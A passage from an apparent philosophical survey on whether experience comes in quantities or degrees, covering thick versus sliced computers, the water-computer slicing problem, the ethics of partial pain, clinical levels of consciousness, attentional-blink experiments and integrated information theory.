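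A functionalist can also accept everything Bostrom says about unreliable gates and still have no reason to expect Joe's experience to decrease. In the unreliable computer, the quantity of experience fell because the gates became less reliable, but the chips in Chalmers's series do exactly what the neurons did. If a neuron responds to a signal with a certain probability, its replacement chip must respond with the same probability, or Joe would no longer be a functional isomorph of Dave.

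Someone who expects the quantity of Joe's experience to decrease must think that silicon produces less experience than living tissue even when it does the same job. That person can use the idea of a fractional quantity to explain why Joe wouldn't notice, but can't rely on Bostrom's argument for it, because that argument assumes that a digital computer running the right program would have experiences.

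## Whether a thicker computer has more experience (2008–2026)

Bostrom held that a thick copper computer has one stream of experience, and that dividing it into two thin computers with insulation produces two streams. Some people object that the thin computers contain no more copper than the thick one did, so the thick one may already have had as much experience as both together. If so, fractional quantities of experience wouldn't depend on machines that finish their programs by luck, because a computer one and a half times as thick as another would have one and a half times as much experience.

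### Brains like sheets of paper

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, asked how a thick brain becomes two thin ones in a story about an alien species, the Ebborians. He published it on 25 April 2008, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Where Physics Meets Experience*, a notice that later reintroduced the story. The Everything list was discussing Bostrom's paper that month.

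An Ebborian's brain is a flat sheet, and the charges involved in its thinking follow paths in only two dimensions. The Ebborian reproduces by splitting this sheet down its thickness, and it stays conscious throughout. Each new sheet carries the whole pattern, can work alone, and eventually grows thick enough to split again.

A character called Po'mi asks exactly when one consciousness becomes two. De'da replies that the split is very quick, and that no experiment or personal experience could reveal the moment. But Po'mi points out that for many picoseconds the charges in each half still pull on those in the other, so the halves are not quite separate.

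Readers of the story gave two answers familiar from Bostrom's machines. One reader, following Bostrom, suggested that the number of experiences passes through 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and so on, which would fit the gradual physical change. Another compared the split to a galaxy dividing in two, where there is clearly one galaxy at the start and two at the end, but no exact moment when the second appears.

Both answers assume that the Ebborian starts with one experience, however thick its brain is. If a thick sheet instead has twice as much experience as a thin one, the split only divides experience that was already there, and nothing new has to appear during those picoseconds. We could still ask how many subjects there are.

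This view needs a rule relating the amount of experience to thickness, and the obvious one is that they are proportional. But the story, which is partly a parable about quantum mechanics, uses a different rule for probability. The Ebborians' whole planet also keeps splitting, often unevenly, and their chance of finding themselves on one side of a split is proportional to the square of that side's thickness. A side with nine tenths of the thickness is therefore 81 times as likely as the other. If the amount of experience also followed the square, cutting a brain evenly would leave each half with a quarter of the original amount, and half of the total would be lost. The total stays the same under every cut only if the amount is proportional to thickness.

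### Betting on your own thickness

*Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena*, a post that uses bets to test whether a thicker computer has more experience, starts with an argument that it does. If we stick two flat, mirror-image computers together face to face, we get one computer of double thickness, which we can peel apart again. If each half has as much experience when they are together as it had alone, the thick computer has twice as much as a thin one.

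The bets are based on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers toss a coin to decide whether to wake a woman once or twice. If they wake her twice, they make her forget the first waking before the second. Each time she wakes, she has to say how likely each outcome of the toss is. In the computer version, extra computers replace the extra wakings.

Suppose a researcher tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she runs a simulated man on one thin computer, and if it lands tails, she runs him on two. He can't tell which, but he can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of £p, tails gives two buyers a profit of 1 − p each, and heads gives one buyer a loss of p. The expected total gain is ½ × 2(1 − p) − ½ × p, or 1 − 1.5p, which is positive at any price below £2/3, so he should bet as if the probability of tails were 2/3.

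Now suppose that after tails she runs him on one computer of double thickness. There is only one buyer either way, so the average gain is ½ × (1 − p) − ½ × p, and the ticket is worth at most 1/2. Someone who thinks thickness counts must say that the man should still bet at 2/3, and that he should bet at 10/11 if the computer is ten times as thick and at 1000/1001 if it is a thousand times as thick.

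The author rejects these numbers. If two people were in a box and you asked how many meals to order, they would ask for two. A double-thick computer runs the same program as a thin one, so it would ask for one. It also weighs its own interests against other people's exactly as the thin computer does. A programmer could make it measure its thickness and care more about itself when it is thicker, but that extra concern would only be a goal she gave it. She could also make a robot care more about things at high tide, and nobody would take that as evidence that tides produce experience.

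When two thin computers become one thick one, the right odds fall from 2/3 to 1/2. The author attributes this to the researcher now being able to make only one bet instead of two. In this sense, experience comes from the ways a computer can interact with the world, and making it thicker doesn't add any experience.

### What the bets measure

The odds would be the same if nobody felt anything. If the simulated man were replaced with a simple trading program that nobody takes to be conscious, the program should still pay up to 2/3 when tails means two computers and up to 1/2 when tails means one thick computer.

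The odds also depend on the payments. If the researcher sells the two thin computers a single ticket to share, it is worth only 1/2, though anyone who accepts Duplication still counts two experiences. If she sells tickets to the thick computer in pairs but to the thin computer singly, the price a computer should accept for each ticket rises to 2/3, though she hasn't added any experience. The author admits that betting is only a stand-in for probability and fails in some other puzzles. But even if we could work out the right probability without bets, we would still need a reason to treat it as a measure of experience.

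The argument about meals has a similar weakness. Suppose three computers run the whole program separately, and a device compares their answers at the end and sends the majority's order to the restaurant. On Bostrom's account there are three experiences, but the restaurant receives one order, because the number of orders depends on how many outputs the system has.

The thick computer's ordinary level of selfishness doesn't count against its having more experience either. Bostrom said that a larger quantity of the same pain feels no different, so a subject with twice the quantity couldn't tell, and would behave just as the thin computer does. But then behaviour could never be evidence for the extra experience, so the case that thickness adds experience depends on the argument about sticking two computers together.

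That argument depends on how the computers are joined. If a layer of glue insulates them, they are still two computers running separate processes, and a believer in Duplication will count two experiences. If copper touches copper, current can pass between the halves, and neither can behave differently from the other. Bostrom would say that there is then only one experience. Insisting that each half has kept its own assumes that experience can't disappear when two computers merge, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

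### The heavier brain

The science-fiction story "The Mirror Chamber" presents the opposing view, and *We need a theory of anthropic measure binding* (mako yass, 2021) restates its argument. You learn that you are one of two brains, and you want to know which, because different things are about to happen to them. One is an older model with a lot of mass. The other consists of three identical brains that control one body and run in step to protect against errors. Together, the three have half the mass of the older brain.

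The probability that you are the heavy brain is 1/4 if every brain counts equally and 2/3 if brains count by mass. One could also answer 1/2, because each system controls one body or because both perform roughly the same computation. mako yass rejects both reasons, arguing that how much a system can do in the world doesn't tell you how likely you are to be that system, and that nature doesn't store identical patterns only once, as a simulation might to save computing power. Of the two remaining answers, mako yass leans towards weighting by mass and energy, but admits that this makes it hard to explain why anyone finds themselves in a living brain.

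In the discussion of "The Mirror Chamber", a critic objected that giving more weight to a larger brain amounts to dividing it, treating the left half of every neuron as one thinker and everything else, including the right halves, as its surroundings. But the left halves constantly interact with the right halves, so such a thinker would have an enormous extra channel of inputs and outputs, and people notice no such channel. The critic concluded that the whole set of undivided neurons does a person's thinking, however big the neurons are.

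mako yass answered that we can weigh a bucket of water without distinguishing its molecules, and people did so for thousands of years before they knew that molecules existed. This is a good reply if the aim is only to show that something can have an amount without having parts that we count. But it gives up the main reason for thinking that a heavier brain has more experience. In the argument about sticking two computers together, the thick one had more because each half had an experience of its own. If the halves of a large brain aren't separate thinkers, we need some other reason to believe that mass matters.

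The critic also argued that if I can't find out my brain's mass just by thinking, I shouldn't assign probabilities as though I knew something about it. I can't find out how many copies of me exist by thinking either, but it still made sense to bet at 2/3 on there being two thin computers, because if there are two, two people are betting and both win. A heavy brain contains only one person who would be right about being heavy, so to get 2/3 from its mass, we have to assume that being heavy gives it more than one share of the chance of being me.

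Mass is also a crude measure. One commenter on the 2021 post pointed out that it includes parts that do no computing, such as bone, and suggested counting the energy a brain uses for computation. mako yass asked how to separate this energy from the constant motion of the brain's particles. Another commenter, Nora Belrose, objected that counting mass or energy gives a more efficient brain less weight even if it has all the same experiences. She suggested measuring the information a system processes per second, but later withdrew the idea. On that measure, thickness would make no difference, since a thick wire that carries the same signals as a thin one processes no more information.

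If amounts of experience determine what you should expect to see next, you could make yourself likely to see a winning lottery ticket by arranging to have more experience if you win. *The Anthropic Trilemma* describes someone who arranges for a trillion copies of their program to run for a short time if their ticket wins, and then to merge. The odds against winning are a billion to one, but weighting by copies makes them a thousand to one in favour of seeing a win. If mass counts, the person could run on much thicker wires for those few seconds instead of making copies. Hardly anyone will believe that thicker wires could make them likely to see a winning ticket, but counting copies leads to the same kind of result. This is therefore a problem for anyone who uses the amount of experience to decide what to expect, even if they don't think thickness matters.

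### A computer made of running water

People who think a thicker computer has more experience want the total amount of experience to stay the same when a computer splits. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022) based the Slicing Problem, their argument against computationalism, on this idea. They describe a computer that splits at the push of a button.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's computer uses water in pipes instead of current in wires. A stream of water stands for 1 and no stream stands for 0. In an AND gate, two jets aim at each other across a gap. If both are on, they collide, and the water falls into a cup that leads to the output pipe. If only one is on, its water shoots past the cup and runs down a drain. Swapping the drain and the output pipe makes an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. Feeding an AND gate's output and a constant stream into an XOR gate makes a NAND gate,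 which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. With enough NAND gates, plus memory and a clock, we can build an ordinary computer. For the clock, they suggest a cup that fills at a steady rate and empties whenever it is full.

These gates work in two dimensions, so the depth of the streams, front to back, doesn't affect the computation. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cut a slit along every pipe and gate and fit a thin, rigid sheet that can slide into it. Pressing the button slides the sheet in and divides every stream along its direction of flow, into a front half and a back half. Each half still flows or doesn't flow as the program requires, so two computers are now running the same program. Food colouring added at the front never reaches the back. Pressing the button again pulls out the sheet, and the streams merge.

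This is close to Bostrom's copper computer, but it has some advantages as a thought experiment. Nobody has to rebuild any part or adjust a power supply, the change is reversible, and the amount of water stays the same. But the button makes it easy to overlook an intermediate stage, when the sheet is only partway in and water can still pass around its edge. This stage resembles the leaky insulation that led Bostrom to fractional amounts of experience.

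Suppose running the program is enough for a toothache. If we count each run separately, as Duplication does, pressing the button creates a second toothache. We could slice both halves again, and after ten rounds there would be 1,024 toothaches in the same amount of water, if the streams could still flow in such thin layers. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call an operation like this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit", a simple manipulation that increases the number of identical conscious beings without changing the mass of the system.

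They find this troubling for two reasons. Like Chalmers, they are suspicious of the idea that a small physical change could make a whole field of experience appear or vanish. They also suggest that the total amount of experience should be connected in some way, even if a complicated one, to the amount of physical stuff that produces it.

Computationalists can reject this second idea, because many things multiply without extra material. If a thick card with the word EXIT cut through it is split into two thinner cards, each is a stencil of the whole word, because the word depends on the shape of the holes. There are now two stencils, but no more card than before. Computationalists think that experience similarly depends on organization, so they have no reason to expect the total to stay fixed. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy agree that a computationalist can accept the multiplication, but they think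 that anyone who does so has a duty to respond to the ethical questions it raises. Possible responses include accepting the ethical consequences and adopting an ethical theory that doesn't depend on the experiences of separate conscious beings.

### When the halves begin to differ

We might instead accept Unification, on which both halves share a single toothache, so the button does not multiply toothaches. But someone could then disturb one half slightly, so that the two programs are no longer in exactly the same state. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy consider three replies a defender of Unification could give.

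The defender could say that any difference, however small, produces a second experience. But then nudging one half would be an exploit too, and we could slice the computer many times and nudge each piece differently. The defender could instead say that the second experience appears only when the differences reach some threshold, but then the exploit happens at the threshold.

The remaining option is that the second experience appears gradually, as the halves drift apart. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that we couldn't say which half was adding the extra fraction, because each is a slightly altered version of the other. They also ask what a fraction of an experience could mean if conscious beings come in whole numbers.

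The first of these objections has a simple answer. Suppose each half has an experience with ten parts, eight of which are the same in both. If we count shared parts once, there are 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 parts, or 1.2 times as many as in one experience. We don't have to assign the extra 0.2 to either half, just as we don't have to say which of two overlapping circles adds the area beyond that of one circle. Every part counted is whole, so the sum doesn't involve Bostrom's fractional quantities.

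Their second objection is harder to answer, because the parts of an experience belong to a subject. If the halves share the sound of a song but see lamps of different colours, either one subject sees both colours, or two subjects share one experience of the song. The first is hard to believe, because neither half has any sign of the other's lamp. Unification allows the second kind of sharing for complete experiences, but here two subjects would share only part of an experience.

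### Making the amount physical

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy would rather avoid the choice. One way is to say, as Zuboff came to think, that the whole universe has only one subject, so slicing can't add another. They put more hope in theories on which consciousness depends on a physical quantity and not only on a program. They want such a theory to explain how much consciousness a system has, why experience is unified and has boundaries, and what consciousness does that made it useful in evolution.

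They think the best candidates are theories that identify consciousness with a pattern in a physical field, such as the brain's electromagnetic field. If the amount of consciousness depends on the energy in the field, cutting a system in two divides that energy between the halves. There may then be two subjects, but the total amount of experience hasn't increased. Some fields might also have no spare dimension along which to cut them into two copies.

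A theory of this kind still has to explain what the halves are missing. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that they might run more slowly, make more errors or have less intense experiences. Slower or less reliable halves would at least behave differently. But if both halves run at full speed and report the same agonizing toothache, while each feels a milder one, then both are wrong about their own pain, as Joe was about his colours. The theory avoids this if each half has the same pain in half the quantity. Bostrom reached this idea by assuming computationalism, but it is also useful to people who reject computationalism.

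### Where the objection belongs

Campero and colleagues classify objections to consciousness in digital computers by level and by strength. An objection can concern a system's outputs for given inputs, the steps that produce those outputs, or the physical material that carries out the steps. The weakest objections say that consciousness depends on more than computation but leave digital consciousness possible. Stronger ones say that digital consciousness would be very hard to build, and the strongest say that it is impossible. Campero and colleagues place the slicing objection at the physical level and in the strongest group.

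The slicing argument shows that if the water computer is conscious, cutting it in two has results that some people find hard to believe. That doesn't seem enough to establish that the computer was never conscious. We would also need the premise that these results are impossible, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy don't claim.

Campero and colleagues also mention a problem from Derek Shiller that is closer to what real computers do. A single processor can run two programs by switching rapidly between them, doing a few steps of one and then a few of the other. Shiller asks whether their experiences would merge, alternate or remain separate. This reverses the slicing case, where one program runs on two pieces of hardware. Someone who measures experience by mass has to decide whether to count the whole processor or only half of it for each program, and the processor's mass doesn't determine which.

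Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give a stricter account of when a physical system really has a certain computational structure, which helps with some of these cases. They require the states in that structure to be the system's own, meaning the states must affect how the system behaves when disturbed. They compare two systems by asking how every suitable intervention on each, including interventions on internal parts, would change what we could then measure.

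One of their examples has two registers, x and y, each containing 0 or 1, and an input. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input was 1, and 0 otherwise. If we build the registers from copper, together they have four possible states, however thick the copper is. Setting the upper half of a register to 1 also sets the lower half to 1, because current flows between them. If we insulate the halves from each other, we can set each separately, so the machine has sixteen possible states. Each half of the machine then has the original structure, but the machine as a whole no longer does. Applied this way, the account supports Bostrom's view that insulation matters, and thickness makes no difference.

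Showing that two systems have the same structure isn't enough to show that there are two experiences. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on this kind of structure, any system that has it will have the same conscious properties as the original. Zuboff could agree and still say that both halves produce the same single toothache. The account also doesn't yet cover the leaky sheet, because Kanai and Ma define the structure only for deterministic systems. They say that extending it to random ones raises questions they haven't settled.

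### Half a pain

If quantities of pain are real, we have to decide how much they matter. mako yass makes the most direct proposal, which is that the weight that determines how likely you are to be a given brain also determines how much to care about what that brain feels. mako yass therefore thinks it would be a catastrophic waste to make a heaven for artificial brains that have almost no weight. The argument for this proposal rests largely on mako yass's own values and the assumption that other people's are similar. A commenter replied that there is no fact about how likely you are to be a given brain beyond how much we care about it. If that is right, a brain's thickness can't give us a reason to care about it more. Bostrom was more cautious, and said only that knowing the fraction might one day be ethically important.

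Suppose the woman with the burned hand can take a drug that halves the intensity of her pain or one that halves its quantity and leaves it feeling exactly as it does now. She will surely take the first, because she could never tell that the second had done anything. Her choice counts against a simple argument that a pain at half quantity is half as bad, which is that two such pains contain as much pain as one full one, and only the total matters. Someone who cares only about the total has to consider the two drugs equally good.

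A defender of quantity can point out that it is worse for two people to be in pain than for one, even though neither suffers more because of the other. But the second person adds a complaint of her own. When the quantity of one person's pain falls by half, she has the same complaint as before, and it is hard to see why we should take it only half as seriously.

The views also disagree about what would make things worse for a computer that is suffering:

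| What someone does to it | If each separate run counts | If thickness counts | If identical experiences count once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the program on a second, identical computer | Twice as much pain | Twice as much pain | No change |
| Slices it into two thinner computers | Twice as much pain | No change | No change |
| Makes it twice as thick | No change | Twice as much pain | No change |
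| Merges it with an identical copy | Half as much pain in total | No change | No change |

If a thicker computer has more experience, we could remove nine tenths of a program's suffering by moving the program to a chip with a tenth of the metal, even though it would still output the same pleas for help. Applied to people, the same rule implies that someone with a 1.5-kilogram brain suffers 25% more from the same headache than someone with a 1.2-kilogram brain, and few people would let a doctor set priorities on that basis.

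Counting separate runs as separate beings has odd results too. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that if we can change the number of conscious beings with a button, we may have a duty not to reduce it, since that would resemble killing. They compare this with general anaesthesia, which most people don't think is wrong in itself. But a patient usually wakes up, whereas pulling out the sheet leaves one being where there were two. The remaining being still has all the memories and plans that both had, so nothing either cared about has been lost, except perhaps the existence of the other.

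Counting identical experiences only once has the strangest practical implication. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, who are suffering in slightly different ways. If Alice's pain is 4 on some scale and Bob's and Carol's are 6 each, the total is 16. If we changed their brains until all three were in exactly the same state, with a pain of 6, then on this view there would be only one experience and the total would be 6. Total suffering would fall even though Alice would be worse off and nobody would be better off.

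Someone who can't decide between these views can still use the table. In every column, copying, slicing or thickening a suffering computer does not reduce the pain, and merging it with an identical copy does not increase it. For a happy computer, the same reasoning would favour copying and thickening, and would count against merging.

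## Whether some creatures or states are more conscious than others (2004–2025)

Doctors, psychologists and animal researchers also talk about degrees of consciousness, as when they say that a lightly sedated patient is less conscious than someone who is wide awake, or that a newborn baby is less conscious than its parents. Bostrom warned that such cases are poor examples of fractional quantity, because the experience of a baby or someone drifting off to sleep certainly differs in quality from an alert adult's, but may or may not differ in quantity as well. Whether one creature can be more conscious than another is therefore a separate question from whether experience comes in fractional amounts, and some philosophers argue that the answer is no.

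### Half awake

In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Peter Carruthers describes a patient on a hospital trolley who is barely awake as an anaesthetic takes effect and hears only an indistinct mumble of voices. Carruthers accepts that people can be more or less awake and that their perceptions can be more or less distinct. But he argues that it is still definitely like something to be barely awake or to hear a mumble. He concludes that a mental state either is phenomenally conscious or isn't, and that it makes no sense to call it partly conscious.

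This shows that the patient is conscious, but not that she is as conscious as the surgeon. A towel with a few drops of water on it is definitely wet, but a towel that has fallen in the bath is wetter. To rule out degrees of consciousness, Carruthers also has to claim that the patient and the surgeon differ only in other respects, such as how alert they are or what they can make out.

### One scale for every patient

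In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that states of consciousness can't be ranked on a single scale, as neurologists often rank them. The usual ranking puts coma at the bottom, followed by the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, and then the minimally conscious state, in which they sometimes show small signs, such as following a mirror with their eyes. Full wakefulness is at the top, and people try to fit sleep, sedation and epileptic seizures in between.

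Part of their case resembles Carruthers's argument. They think that being conscious means having a subjective point of view, and that a creature either has one or doesn't. In Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016), Hohwy says that a person is always either conscious or not, but can vary in how much they are conscious of and what they do with it.

They also argue that even if consciousness came in degrees, we couldn't rank these states by it as we rank people by age or blood pressure. States of consciousness differ in what can enter experience (some may allow sounds and colours but not the meanings of words) and in what people can do with their experiences, such as reason about them, remember them or act on them. Suppose a woman is dreaming about a crowded street while a man lies under light sedation. She sees faces and shop windows but won't respond when someone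 calls her name. He is aware of little except a murmur and a hand holding his, but he can squeeze the hand when asked. Her experience contains more and he has more control, and there is no obvious way to weigh these differences to decide who is more conscious.

In 2006, Owen and his colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and a scanner detected the same kind of brain activity as in healthy volunteers. She apparently understood whole sentences, although her behaviour put her near the bottom of the scale of consciousness. According to Medical Xpress, doctors might do better to ask what such patients are conscious of, for example whether they hear their relatives' voices or only noise, and this could require brain imaging.

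That is good advice for doctors, but the argument doesn't rule out every comparison. A marathon runner with a bad back and a weightlifter with asthma may be impossible to rank by health, yet both are healthier than a man with a bad back, asthma and pneumonia. Similarly, a patient in a deep stupor might have less in her experience, and less control, than either the dreamer or the sedated man. Someone who believes in degrees can say that she is less conscious than both without ranking those two against each other.

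### What would count as a degree

In 2020 Lee was also wary. He recommended discussing graded features such as intensity directly, and avoiding talk of degrees of sentience until somebody had explained what it meant. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, offers an explanation. He argues that the main objections fail, and then says what a graded property must be like to count as degrees of consciousness. Roughly, it has to meet two conditions:

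1. Every conscious creature has some of it, and no unconscious creature has any.
2. If two creatures have different amounts of it, they differ in their consciousness, and not merely in something that accompanies consciousness.

Heart rate fails the first condition, because the heart of a patient in a coma still beats. The intensity of pain fails it too, since people can be conscious without being in pain. The number of things a creature experiences at once is a better candidate, because a creature is conscious if and only if it experiences at least one thing, and adding a sound or a colour to its experience changes what it is like to be that creature.

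Lee concludes that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees, though whether it does depends on which theory is true. Most theories connect experience with something that varies in amount, such as information or attention, and more of it often means a richer or clearer experience.

Hohwy agrees that people differ in how much they are conscious of, and denies only that this makes some of them more conscious than others. To that extent, he and Lee disagree only about words. But they would still face a substantive problem if several properties met Lee's conditions and ranked people differently. Someone staring at a candle in a dark room may experience fewer things than a tired commuter, but more vividly. If vividness and number both qualify, we need a theory of consciousness to determine which person is more conscious, or whether either is.

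### The word "conscious"

Linguists divide adjectives by how they behave in comparisons. "Tall" is gradable, but having some height isn't enough to make someone tall. "Wet" is also gradable, and any amount of moisture is enough to make something wet, so linguists call it a minimal-standard adjective. "Prime" isn't gradable, since no number is more prime than another.

Lee and Mankowitz argue that "conscious", in the phenomenal sense, sometimes works like "wet", which applies to anything even slightly wet but still allows some things to be wetter than others. If so, Carruthers is right that a barely conscious patient is definitely conscious, but wrong to infer that nobody could be more conscious than she is. Lee and Mankowitz also answer the objection that consciousness may not come in degrees because we can't say there is "slightly something it is like" to be a newt. The phrase itself may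 be the problem, since we also can't say there is "slightly something" in a glass that contains very little water.

Grammar can't settle how consciousness works. When a nurse says that a patient is more conscious today, she may mean only that he is more awake. Lee and Mankowitz argue that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others, but the answer could still be no.

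### Bostrom's quantity and Lee's conditions

Fractional quantity meets Lee's first condition. In Bostrom's series of computers, a machine with no pain has a quantity of zero, and every machine with a quantity above zero has some pain.

It seems to fail the second, because Bostrom holds that 0.3 of a pain feels just like a whole pain. If a difference in consciousness has to be a difference in what the experience is like, his quantity isn't a degree of consciousness.

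He could read the condition more loosely, so that any difference in the amount of experience would be enough. But two soaked towels aren't wetter than one, even though they hold more water. Likewise, when a second person in a room develops a headache, there is more pain in the room, but nobody is more conscious than before. Bostrom explains fractions by comparison with adding a second sufferer, so the computer with 0.3 of a pain is better described as containing less consciousness than as being less conscious.

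So the two debates are more independent than the shared word "degree" suggests. Even if Carruthers is right that nobody can be more conscious than anybody else, a computer might still contain 0.3 of an experience. Showing that a sedated patient is literally less conscious than her surgeon would not support fractional quantities of experience either.

### Do people half see things?

Psychologists have tested whether awareness of a picture or a word comes in degrees. Many of their experiments use the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream of images when it appears between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the first. People can therefore see a word on one trial and miss it on the next, even though the screen shows the same thing both times.

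Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene used this effect in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004). Participants watched a stream of letter strings in which the first target was XOOX or OXXO and the second was a number written as a word. They then rated how visible the word had been by moving a cursor along a 21-position scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". Participants either rated a word about as visible as words outside the blink or reported that they hadn't seen it. If the blink had made the words fainter, many ratings should have fallen in the middle. Participants weren't simply ignoring the middle of the scale, because they used it when the experimenters made words hard to see by masking them, which means showing another image straight afterwards.

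Individual ratings matter here because averages can mislead. If someone sees a word perfectly on half the trials and not at all on the rest, their average rating on a scale from 1 to 4 is 2.5, which looks like half-seeing even though no single experience was in between.

Other experiments found intermediate experiences. In 2004 Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard briefly showed people coloured shapes in different positions and asked them to develop their own categories for how clearly they saw them. This produced a four-point scale: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. In 2011 Sander Nieuwenhuis and Roy de Kleijn reported four attentional-blink experiments that varied how participants reported their awareness and what they had to look for. With these changes, the all-or-none pattern became more gradual or disappeared.

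Bert Windey and Axel Cleeremans tried to reconcile these findings in *Consciousness as a Graded and an All-or-None Phenomenon* (2015). They proposed that awareness of simple features, such as colours and edges, is graded, while awareness of meanings is closer to all-or-none. This is plausible because a patch can look faintly red, whereas it is hard to see how someone could faintly grasp that a word means seven. They had tested the idea with Wim Gevers in 2013 by flashing coloured digits for about 10 to 80 milliseconds and then masking them. One group judged the colour of each digit, and another judged whether it was larger or smaller than five. With longer exposures, accuracy and ratings on the four-point scale both rose more gradually for colour than for number.

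This would explain why Sergent and Dehaene, who used words, got such different results from Ramsøy and Overgaard, who used shapes and colours. But judging a meaning is also a different kind of judgement from judging a feature. A participant may have a definite experience of a curve she glimpses and still have to guess the digit. Her ratings might then jump when she identifies the digit, even though her visual experience has been improving smoothly.

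These experiments are also limited in what they can show about phenomenal consciousness. Every participant was wide awake and having experiences throughout. Someone who reports a brief glimpse may be fully conscious of something indistinct, just as Carruthers's patient is fully conscious of a mumble. Even if awareness of a word arrives all at once, the person's total experience might still grow or shrink by degrees as items enter and leave it.

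### Does broadcasting come in degrees?

Dehaene's results fit global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s. The theory holds that many specialized systems in the brain work at once, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that the systems for reasoning, memory, speech and action can use it. Most versions of the theory are functionalist, because they identify experience by what information does. Dehaene and others found that neural activity caused by a stimulus often either dies away or suddenly spreads and sustains itself. They call the second outcome ignition.

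Carruthers, who accepts the theory, takes ignition as support for his view that experience is all-or-nothing, at least in humans. A commenter on his post objected that no physical process is a perfectly sharp step, and that even a light takes time to come on after someone presses the switch. This hardly matters for psychology, since a steep enough curve can produce all-or-none reports. But if experience just is broadcasting, then under the theory it is unclear whether the brain is having an experience for a few milliseconds during each ignition.

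The number of systems that receive the broadcast can also vary. Under some sedatives, patients answer questions but remember nothing afterwards. Someone could define degrees of consciousness by the number of systems reached. Information in these patients would then be less conscious than before if it still reached their systems for speech and reasoning but no longer reached memory in the usual way. To meet Lee's second condition, however, each loss would have to change what the patient's experience is like, and failing to form a memory might not do that.

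The same difficulty affects comparisons between species. Carruthers points out that the systems receiving a broadcast in a monkey, a salmon or a honey bee resemble human ones in some respects and differ in others. He thinks phenomenal consciousness has no degrees, so he rejects the natural suggestion that these animals' states are less conscious the less they resemble ours, and concludes that there is no fact about whether the animals have it. Lee could reject his premise. But even if consciousness has degrees, resemblance to human beings isn't obviously a measure of them. A bee's state may differ from ours because it isn't available for speech, and we can't infer from this that the bee experiences it less consciously.

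Carruthers applies his conclusion to infants and some adults with brain damage. Another commenter had asked him about people who have lost language or the ability to introspect, or who lie silent and motionless after damage near the front of the brain. We usually regard such people as conscious if they show any awareness of their surroundings. Carruthers replied that such intuitions carry no weight. In his view, once we know what an infant can perceive and think, there is nothing more to find out. People who believe there is a fact about whether an infant feels pain will take this as a reason to reject either his premise about degrees or his theory.

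### A number for consciousness

In 2004 the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory, on which consciousness comes in degrees. How conscious a system is depends on a number, Φ (phi). Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, describes Φ as a measure of how far the whole system influences its parts while the parts keep distinct functions. A heap of unconnected components would have a Φ of zero, because the whole does nothing that the parts don't do separately. If the theory is right, the dreamer and the sedated man can be ranked by how conscious they are, whatever mixture of content and control each has.

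The theory also has a rule about where a conscious system begins and ends. A system isn't conscious as a whole if one of its subsystems has a higher Φ than the whole. This lets the theory attribute consciousness to the brain, or a large part of it, without attributing it to the whole body.

Φ depends on how a system is wired, not only on what it does. We can see this with Kanai and Ma's network of two registers, x and y, which both start at 0. At each step, x copies the old y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input was 1. The output is y. The network is recurrent, meaning that signals can travel round a loop, here from x to y and back.

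An engineer can get the same outputs from a feedforward network, in which signals travel only one way. The network has a row of three cells. Each new input goes into the first cell, and every cell passes its old contents to the next. The output is 1 if exactly one of the first and third cells contains a 1.

| Step | Input | Registers (x, y) | Row of cells | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
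| 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

The two networks give the same outputs for all sixteen possible sequences of four inputs. For longer runs the engineer has to add more cells, and a run of a hundred steps takes ninety-nine of them. Anyone who saw only the inputs and outputs during the run couldn't tell the networks apart.

To calculate Φ, we find the cut that least reduces the system's influence on itself, where cutting a connection means replacing its signal with noise. Cutting either connection between x and y stops one register from responding to the other, so Φ is above zero. In the row of cells, no signals travel backwards, so a cut that affects only backward signals changes nothing and Φ is zero. According to integrated information theory, the registers therefore have a tiny amount of consciousness and the row of cells has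 none.

Functionalists can accept that these networks differ. The networks have the same outputs but different internal organization, so they aren't functional isomorphs, and Chalmers's principle doesn't require them to have the same experiences. The conflict with functionalism comes instead from Tononi and Christof Koch's 2015 claim that even a computer simulating every neuron and synapse of a human brain would experience nothing. In Shanahan's account, their reason is that each transistor depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, so the computer would form many small systems with a very low Φ, whatever program it was running.

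### Tononi's twin

Shanahan tests this claim by imagining tiny robots in the brain that send each neuron's input signals to an external computer and pass on the output the computer calculates. As the computer takes over more neurons, it also takes over the connections between them, and the physical loops that keep Φ high disappear. Swapping each neuron for a chip wouldn't be enough, because chips with the same physical connections might preserve those loops.

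A functionalist expects the person's experience to continue throughout. Shanahan says that on Tononi and Koch's view, Φ would decrease and consciousness would fade away. Their rule about boundaries might also produce sudden changes. If a cluster of the remaining neurons came to have a higher Φ than the whole, the conscious system would immediately shrink to that cluster, even though the Φ values had changed gradually.

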